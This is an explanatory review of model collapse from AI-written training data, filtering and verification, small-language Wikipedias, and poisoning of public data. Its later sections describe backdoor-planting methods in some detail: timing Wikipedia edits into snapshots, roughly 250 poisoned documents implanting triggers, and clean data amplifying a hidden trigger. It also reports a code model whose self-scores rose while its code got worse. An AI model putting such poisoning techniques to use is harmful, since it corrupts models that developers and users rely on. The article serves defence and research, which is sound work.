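Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested a mixture of human and AI-written text over 20 generations. In each generation, they trained a small model on texts from a growing pool, then added 4,000 more texts, some written by the model and the rest newly sampled from people. On one set of Twitter posts, quality and variety barely changed when AI wrote a sixteenth of the new texts. Both fell when it wrote an eighth and fell further at a quarter, and the decline levelled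 off when the AI-written share reached about a half.

Detectors put the AI-written share of Wikipedia's new articles and drafts at 15–20%. Models trained on Wikipedia may not deteriorate as the Twitter models did, because the share among all Wikipedia articles is probably far lower and the results varied a lot between datasets. On Wikipedia paragraphs, the biggest losses came at intermediate shares of AI text, for which Kovač and colleagues had only a tentative explanation.

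A comparison of 800 groups of texts suggests that quality offers some protection, since better-written material tended to degrade less. The effects also stayed mostly within one kind of source. Many AI-written Reddit posts might therefore have little effect on a model's encyclopedic writing, but clean Wikipedia articles may not make up for bad Reddit posts.

### How can selection make AI-written data useful?

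The simplest experiments train each model on the previous model's unfiltered output. Tests, reviewers and users reject some contributions to open-source code, package registries and Wikipedia, and this filtering can completely change the result.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, a standard problem in linear algebra whose answers a computer can check. In 60.4% of cases, at least one of the model's 50 candidate answers was within 1% of the correct value. The candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2% of cases. The model often produced a good answer without rating it the most probable, so an outside checker could select training data much better than the model's usual output.

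The checker does not have to be perfect. Suppose a share p of the AI's answers to yes-or-no questions is wrong, and the checker keeps each right answer with probability a and each wrong one with probability b. In a simplified setting with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that the next model learns the right answers if:

p < 1 / (1 + b/a)

Below this limit, the checker keeps more right answers than wrong ones. If it keeps 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the limit is 75% wrong answers. Without a checker, a and b are both 1, and the limit is 50%. Beyond the limit, the new model learns the opposite of the truth. Real code can be wrong in many ways and real data are limited, so the change would be less abrupt, but the ratio of b to a still shows how much a check helps.

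Unverified contributions lack this benefit. A maintainer who merges pull requests without reading or testing them accepts right and wrong ones at the same rate. Reviewers who approve whatever looks competent may even favour convincing mistakes. Users provide a later check when they report bugs or correct articles, but a package that no one installs doesn't get that check.

A more capable model can be a worse checker. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries, and using the newer Llama 3 to select among them gave worse results than using Llama 2 itself.

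### What happens to code models?

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round, a model wrote code, a selection rule picked 5,000 samples, and the researchers trained the model on them. They compared using no filter, filtering by fixed rules, and filtering by the model's own scores. The table shows the share of a standard set of Python exercises that the models solved under the best method of each type.

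| Model | At the start | No filter | Fixed rule | Model's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got much worse, whatever the filter. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model, and they describe a case in which a model's scores for its own code rose while the code became less correct. But their results only weakly support that conclusion, because self-scoring did best for three of the four models in the table, and two models did best with no filter on another set of exercises.

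The fixed rules were also very weak checks. They checked only whether Python could compile the code, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. A leap-year function that gives February 2000 only 28 days would pass, because nothing tested whether the answers were right. The experiment also kept no human-written code from one round to the next, so its results apply more to a case where AI-written code replaces human-written code than to a commons where old code remains.

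*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reports a similar experiment with ten generations of a small code model, each trained only on the previous generation's output. The original model became worse at predicting the code as the generations went on, and its perplexity scores, which measure this, became more spread out. This is evidence of drift and growing errors, not of the narrowing in the bell-curve example. The paper warns that such models might write more vulnerable code or miss more vulnerabilities, but it did not measure either.

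There is some evidence that security flaws pass from public code into models. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) studied a common mistake that lets an attacker read files outside the folder a program is meant to share. The mistake is widespread in public projects. Popular chatbots also made it in 76 of 80 code samples, and in 56 of 80 when the prompt asked for secure code. They probably learned it from public code, though the study did not compare models trained with and without the flawed examples.

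A single bad example in a prompt has much less effect. In *SoK* (2025), six models rarely copied a vulnerability from code in the prompt, with increases of only 1.0–5.5%. Training is very different because the same mistake may appear thousands of times in the data.

In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) found vulnerabilities, most of high or critical severity, in code from all seven models they tested. Projects that merge such code unchecked therefore add to the bad examples that later models may learn from. None of these studies followed a flaw through several generations of training, so they can't show whether it becomes more common with each generation.

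### Why does deliberate synthetic data work?

AI developers also train on AI-written text on purpose, and often get better models. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on web text, AI-written text and mixtures of the two. With large amounts of data, models trained on a mixture of one-third AI-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy 5–10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web pages alone.

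Models trained only on AI-rephrased web pages did no better than those trained on ordinary pages, and models trained only on AI-written textbooks did clearly worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks eventually beat ordinary web pages, but one with two-thirds did not. This may be because the sources provide much of the variety. A rephrased page keeps the facts of the original, whereas the AI wrote the textbooks from little more than keywords. Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of training, so their results don't show what happens if developers repeat the process.

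For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers from the AI company PleIAs and several universities trained models entirely on synthetic questions, answers and reasoning based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Their 600-million-parameter model scored 16–17 percentage points higher on multiple-choice tests than otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia itself or on educational PDFs, even after those two models had received extra training in how to answer. It did worse than some competing models on tests of broad web knowledge, as one would expect given its narrow sources.

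This is consistent with the collapse experiments, because the facts came from a fixed set of articles rather than the previous model's output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) similarly concludes from a mathematical analysis that a model trained on synthetic data alone can avoid collapse, provided that the data ultimately depend on stable sources.

The method also makes Wikipedia's accuracy more important. The researchers took most of the articles from lists of important subjects that Wikipedia's volunteers maintain, and generated about 100 training examples from each selected passage. If the passage on Britain's calendar gave the wrong year, the mistake might appear in about 100 training examples.

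Leading models have kept improving while AI-written text has spread across the web. Any harm so far has therefore been smaller than the gains from better methods, more computing power and carefully made synthetic data. This is strong evidence against a rapid general collapse. It is weaker evidence that models are retaining rare knowledge, because a model can improve on nearly every test while losing knowledge that the tests don't cover.

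Most of the collapse experiments used models far smaller than today's best, but greater size may not protect against collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse.

### What can developers do?

Keeping dated archives helps because text from before late 2022 contains very little chatbot writing. Shumailov and colleagues think companies that collected web text early have an advantage, while Schaeffer and colleagues note that the leading labs already have such collections. Newcomers can still get old versions of Wikipedia articles and public code. Archives don't cover a library released last month, so developers need to combine them with newer material. In the *Nature* experiment, keeping even 10% of the original text prevented most of the damage.

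**Filtering the new material.** Developers could try to remove everything AI wrote, but detectors miss about half the files that contain AI-written code. *SynthSentry* (2026) says that earlier studies of collapse describe the problem but don't give developers a way to tell whether an unlabelled collection is safe to use. Removing bad material, whoever wrote it, is more practical for code, because developers can test it automatically. It can also help for reasons unrelated to collapse. *It's All Training* cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which training on seven parts junk to one part useful text cut a model's capacity for useful knowledge by a factor of 20. But a filter that selects typical-looking text may discard the rare cases developers most need to keep.

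Removing duplicates can keep one repeated mistake from dominating a collection. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 leap-year functions, of which 900 are copies of one faulty AI-written version. Removing exact copies leaves one faulty function and 100 others. However, models often produce the same idea with different variable names, and a search for exact copies would miss those. Removing duplicates also can't bring back a case that is already missing. Song and colleagues did not test this method, since their repetition rule checked for repeated material within a single sample.

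*ForTIFAI* (2025) changes how the model learns, using a training method that accounts for models' tendency to write text they are already confident about. Models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began, so the method delays collapse but doesn't prevent it.

Developers should use provenance records to choose training material. Too few contributions carry an AI label for developers to filter by it reliably. Even if the labels were reliable, records of checking would be more useful, because they help developers select material that is correct rather than just written by humans. If the calendar library's records show that an agent's function passed a sound test for February 2000, a developer has a good reason to train on it.

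## Can false or planted material in the commons pass into future models?

Even a model that shows no sign of collapse can learn a particular falsehood, such as that Britain adopted the Gregorian calendar in 1751, if the training data repeats it often enough and contains little correct text on the same point. On a test of 10,000 questions, that mistake would lower the score by a hundredth of a percentage point.

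### How can a false claim become its own source?

In a case that did not involve AI, an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, in 2008 to say that it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up as a joke. Over the next few years the name appeared in several British newspapers and a book from a university press, and the Wikipedia article later cited one of those newspapers as a source for it. The name stayed in the article until 2014.

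This is circular citation, in which a page cites a source that took the claim from that same page. It is hard to catch because the source does contain the claim. An editor who checked the footnote would have found the name in the newspaper.

AI could speed up most of the steps. In an invented example, the wrong year for Britain's calendar might spread like this:

1. An editor pastes in a chatbot's paragraph that gives the year as 1751 and cites a real book that doesn't cover the subject.
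2. Forty websites, some of them AI-written, rephrase the article.
3. A second editor notices the bad footnote and replaces it with a link to one of those websites, which does say 1751.
4. A developer collects the article and the 40 copies as training data. Removing exact duplicates doesn't help, because the wording differs.
5. The next model learns the year from what look like 41 separate sources.

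AI-written articles often cite real sources that don't support their claims, and Wikipedia already cites thousands of largely AI-generated news sites. But the evidence for the whole path from a false claim to a future model is indirect, because it comes from separate studies rather than from tracing one claim into a model.

A model would probably get this date right anyway, because so many other pages give 1752. The risk is greater for an obscure beetle or a village church, where the false version may be the only one online. The coati is a poor test of this, because today's training data will also include accounts of the joke.

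### What happens in small languages?

For some languages, Wikipedia makes up much of the text a model can learn from. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* cites a 2020 estimate that Wikipedia supplied more than half the training data for AI translation of some African languages, including Malagasy, Yoruba and Shona. In 2022, German researchers found that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible online source for 27 languages.

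Much of that text may be bad. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedia editions told MIT Technology Review that 40–60% of the articles in those editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine checked the edition in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, and found machine-translated passages in more than two-thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences.

Greenlandic Wikipedia closed because of such problems. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two people from Greenland had contributed in two decades, according to the September 2025 decision reproduced in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Most articles were short or unintelligible, and machine translation had often produced nonsense, which the only active administrator had to find and delete. Eurac Research's *Greenland* adds that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who couldn't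 read it.

Closing a Wikipedia edition doesn't remove its text from copies that developers already have, and new copies may still appear. In November 2025 someone opened a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator (2025), the tracker for Wikipedia's technical work, asking to end snapshots of closed editions. Staff later marked the ticket as blocked or paused.

The fear is that bad translations will fill Wikipedia, new models will learn from them, and people will use those models to produce more bad translations. That is plausible, but neither MIT Technology Review nor Eurac Research reports measuring a model getting worse in this way.

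A related study, *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024), removed duplicates, near-duplicates and text in the wrong script from every Wikipedia edition except English. This deleted about 29% of the articles but only 12% of the characters. Removing exact duplicates alone deleted almost 60% of the articles in the Yoruba edition, and many of those contained only the word for "reference".

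They then trained small models for 50 languages on the text before and after this filtering, and tested how well the models sorted texts by topic. Most scores barely changed, so the deleted text had been little use. Bots had written almost all of the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a Philippine language, and the Cebuano model did 12% better after filtering. The Acehnese model did worse, probably because Acehnese Wikipedia had only 13,000 articles and filtering removed more than half of them. When Tatariya and colleagues instead adapted an existing multilingual model to Acehnese, filtering helped.

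These experiments show that poor text can limit a model's performance. They don't show that a model learns false statements from it, because the filters checked for repetition and foreign scripts, not errors. A 2023 study cited in *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) offers a closer comparison. Models trained on Arabic articles that bots wrote or people translated using templates did worse than models trained on articles that people wrote themselves.

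The problem extends beyond Wikipedia. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) reports that machine translations make up most of the translated text online in less widely used languages. In *MameLoshnLM* (2026), Katz, Goldman and colleagues examined the Yiddish part of a large web collection and could confirm only 42.2% of the pages as coming from genuine Yiddish sources. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine-translated, and another 21.9% were in Hebrew.

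Katz and colleagues built a cleaner collection of Yiddish text, mostly from 12,300 digitized books, with only 0.3% of the words coming from Wikipedia. They used it to train a model that beat open models of similar size at Yiddish. The clean text may not fully explain the result, since the other models had no such extra training in the language. This approach isn't available for languages with fewer digitized books.

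### Can someone plant material on purpose?

Data poisoning means placing material in training data to change how a model behaves. The commons are an obvious place to try it because anyone can contribute to them and developers are known to train models on their contents.

Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit can still reach models because developers usually train on snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia made on a regular schedule. If a snapshot captures a bad edit before someone reverts it, the edit stays in that snapshot for good, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They estimated from past editing records that well-timed edits could have reached 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other language editions, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and it was higher than the English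 figure in 22 of them.

Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and they thought account blocks and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures. But an attacker may need far less than 6.5%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models, and the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack failed. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. At 0.1%, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the length used in this experiment to poison a model trained on 260 billion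 tokens.

The planted behaviour was a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger phrase. The model produced gibberish when the phrase appeared and wrote normally otherwise. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their percentage in smaller experiments with two other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German, and the other, planted during later training, made a model comply with harmful requests.

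The figure of 250 probably doesn't carry over to false facts. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so the model sees no other document that would train it to respond differently. A false date for Britain's calendar would have to compete with every page that gives the right one. A larger collection would contain more of those pages, though there may be very few for an obscure subject.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that companies give a model before release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

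### Why does it matter that reviewers are overloaded?

Planted material is harder to find when there is more unchecked material around it. Suppose five of 1,000 contributions are malicious and reviewers have time to examine 500, picked at random. On average, they will examine two or three of the malicious ones. If the total grows to 5,000 with the same five malicious contributions, and reviewers can still examine only 500, they will most likely miss at least four of the five.

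Careless contributions also make malicious ones harder to spot. An odd citation or a pointless function might once have made a reviewer suspicious, but now it looks like something pasted from a chatbot. With code, an attacker may not have to get past a reviewer, because anyone can publish a repository and model developers may collect it as training data.

Adding harmless material to poisoned training data can make the poison more effective instead of diluting it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 lists of numbers that a model had written in reply to prompts containing the name Michael. The model had been instructed to answer in German, but the lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data,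 the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Their explanation is that the first set of lists gives the model no way to tell whether the hidden behaviour goes with the name or with the task of continuing a list. The ordinary lists show that it doesn't go with the task, which leaves the name. They express this in a simple formula for the share of the behaviour that the model picks up:

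share = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, the share is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

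In another test, clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers (such as harmful or hostile ones) from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model received the instructions that had accompanied the poisoned examples. A developer who tested each batch of data separately could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful when combined with others.

It is too early to say how much this matters for public data. Clarke and colleagues tested two small language models and an image classifier, using poisoned data they built themselves. They studied only fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows a language model's main training on web text. During main training, most of the text around a planted document would be unrelated to it, and unrelated text had little or no such effect in most of their tests.

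### Has this harmed any model in use?

None of these studies identifies a deployed model harmed by planted or circular material in the commons. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched two image collections for signs that someone had bought expired web addresses to swap the pictures, and found nothing malicious. Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack.

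This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Companies rarely publish their training data, and a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. An ordinary falsehood is hard to trace too. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for the calendar change, it may have learned the year in training, found it in a web search or made it up.

### Which precautions would help?

Carlini and colleagues suggested delaying the release of each snapshot and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. On English Wikipedia, editors had made about half of all reversions within five minutes and 90% within a day, so waiting a day would leave about a fifth as much vandalism in a snapshot as waiting five minutes. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would also make it hard to time a malicious edit to appear in the snapshot, and would protect an estimated 89.5% of articles.

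Both measures take little effort, but they depend on someone noticing the bad edit. A day's delay would not have stopped the Brazilian aardvark hoax, which lasted about six years. It would also do little for a Wikipedia edition with one active administrator.

A model developer could use Wikipedia's edit history to give less weight to sentences that are only a few days old. Age is a better sign of reliability on a busy page than on one that few people read. The history is more useful for finding circular citations, because it shows when a claim first appeared. If the claim is older than the source cited for it, the source may have copied it from Wikipedia. A program could check those dates across the whole encyclopedia, but a person would have to judge the results, since editors often add a newer, independent source to an old sentence.

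In the calendar example, comparing each sentence with its footnote would catch the chatbot's first bad citation but not the later one, because that source does say 1751. Counting how many websites agree doesn't help either if they all copied the same article, so someone has to find out where each of them got the date.

The people who could do this are especially scarce in small languages. Software can't easily replace them, because programs that detect machine translation often fail on languages and translation systems they weren't trained on, according to *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026).

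Developers can test a finished model by asking it about known hoaxes and disputed facts. They should do this after combining all the data, given what Clarke and colleagues found. But developers can't test for a trigger they don't know about or a falsehood they believe themselves.

The tests used to evaluate models can also be contaminated. Some translation tests use sentences from Wikipedia. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports that when a GPT model processed such sentences first, most translation programs scored higher, and in some cases a worse program overtook a better one. A test of facts drawn from Wikipedia could also mislead developers. If an article wrongly says that Britain adopted the Gregorian calendar in 1751 when they write the test, a model that correctly answers 1752 will be marked wrong.
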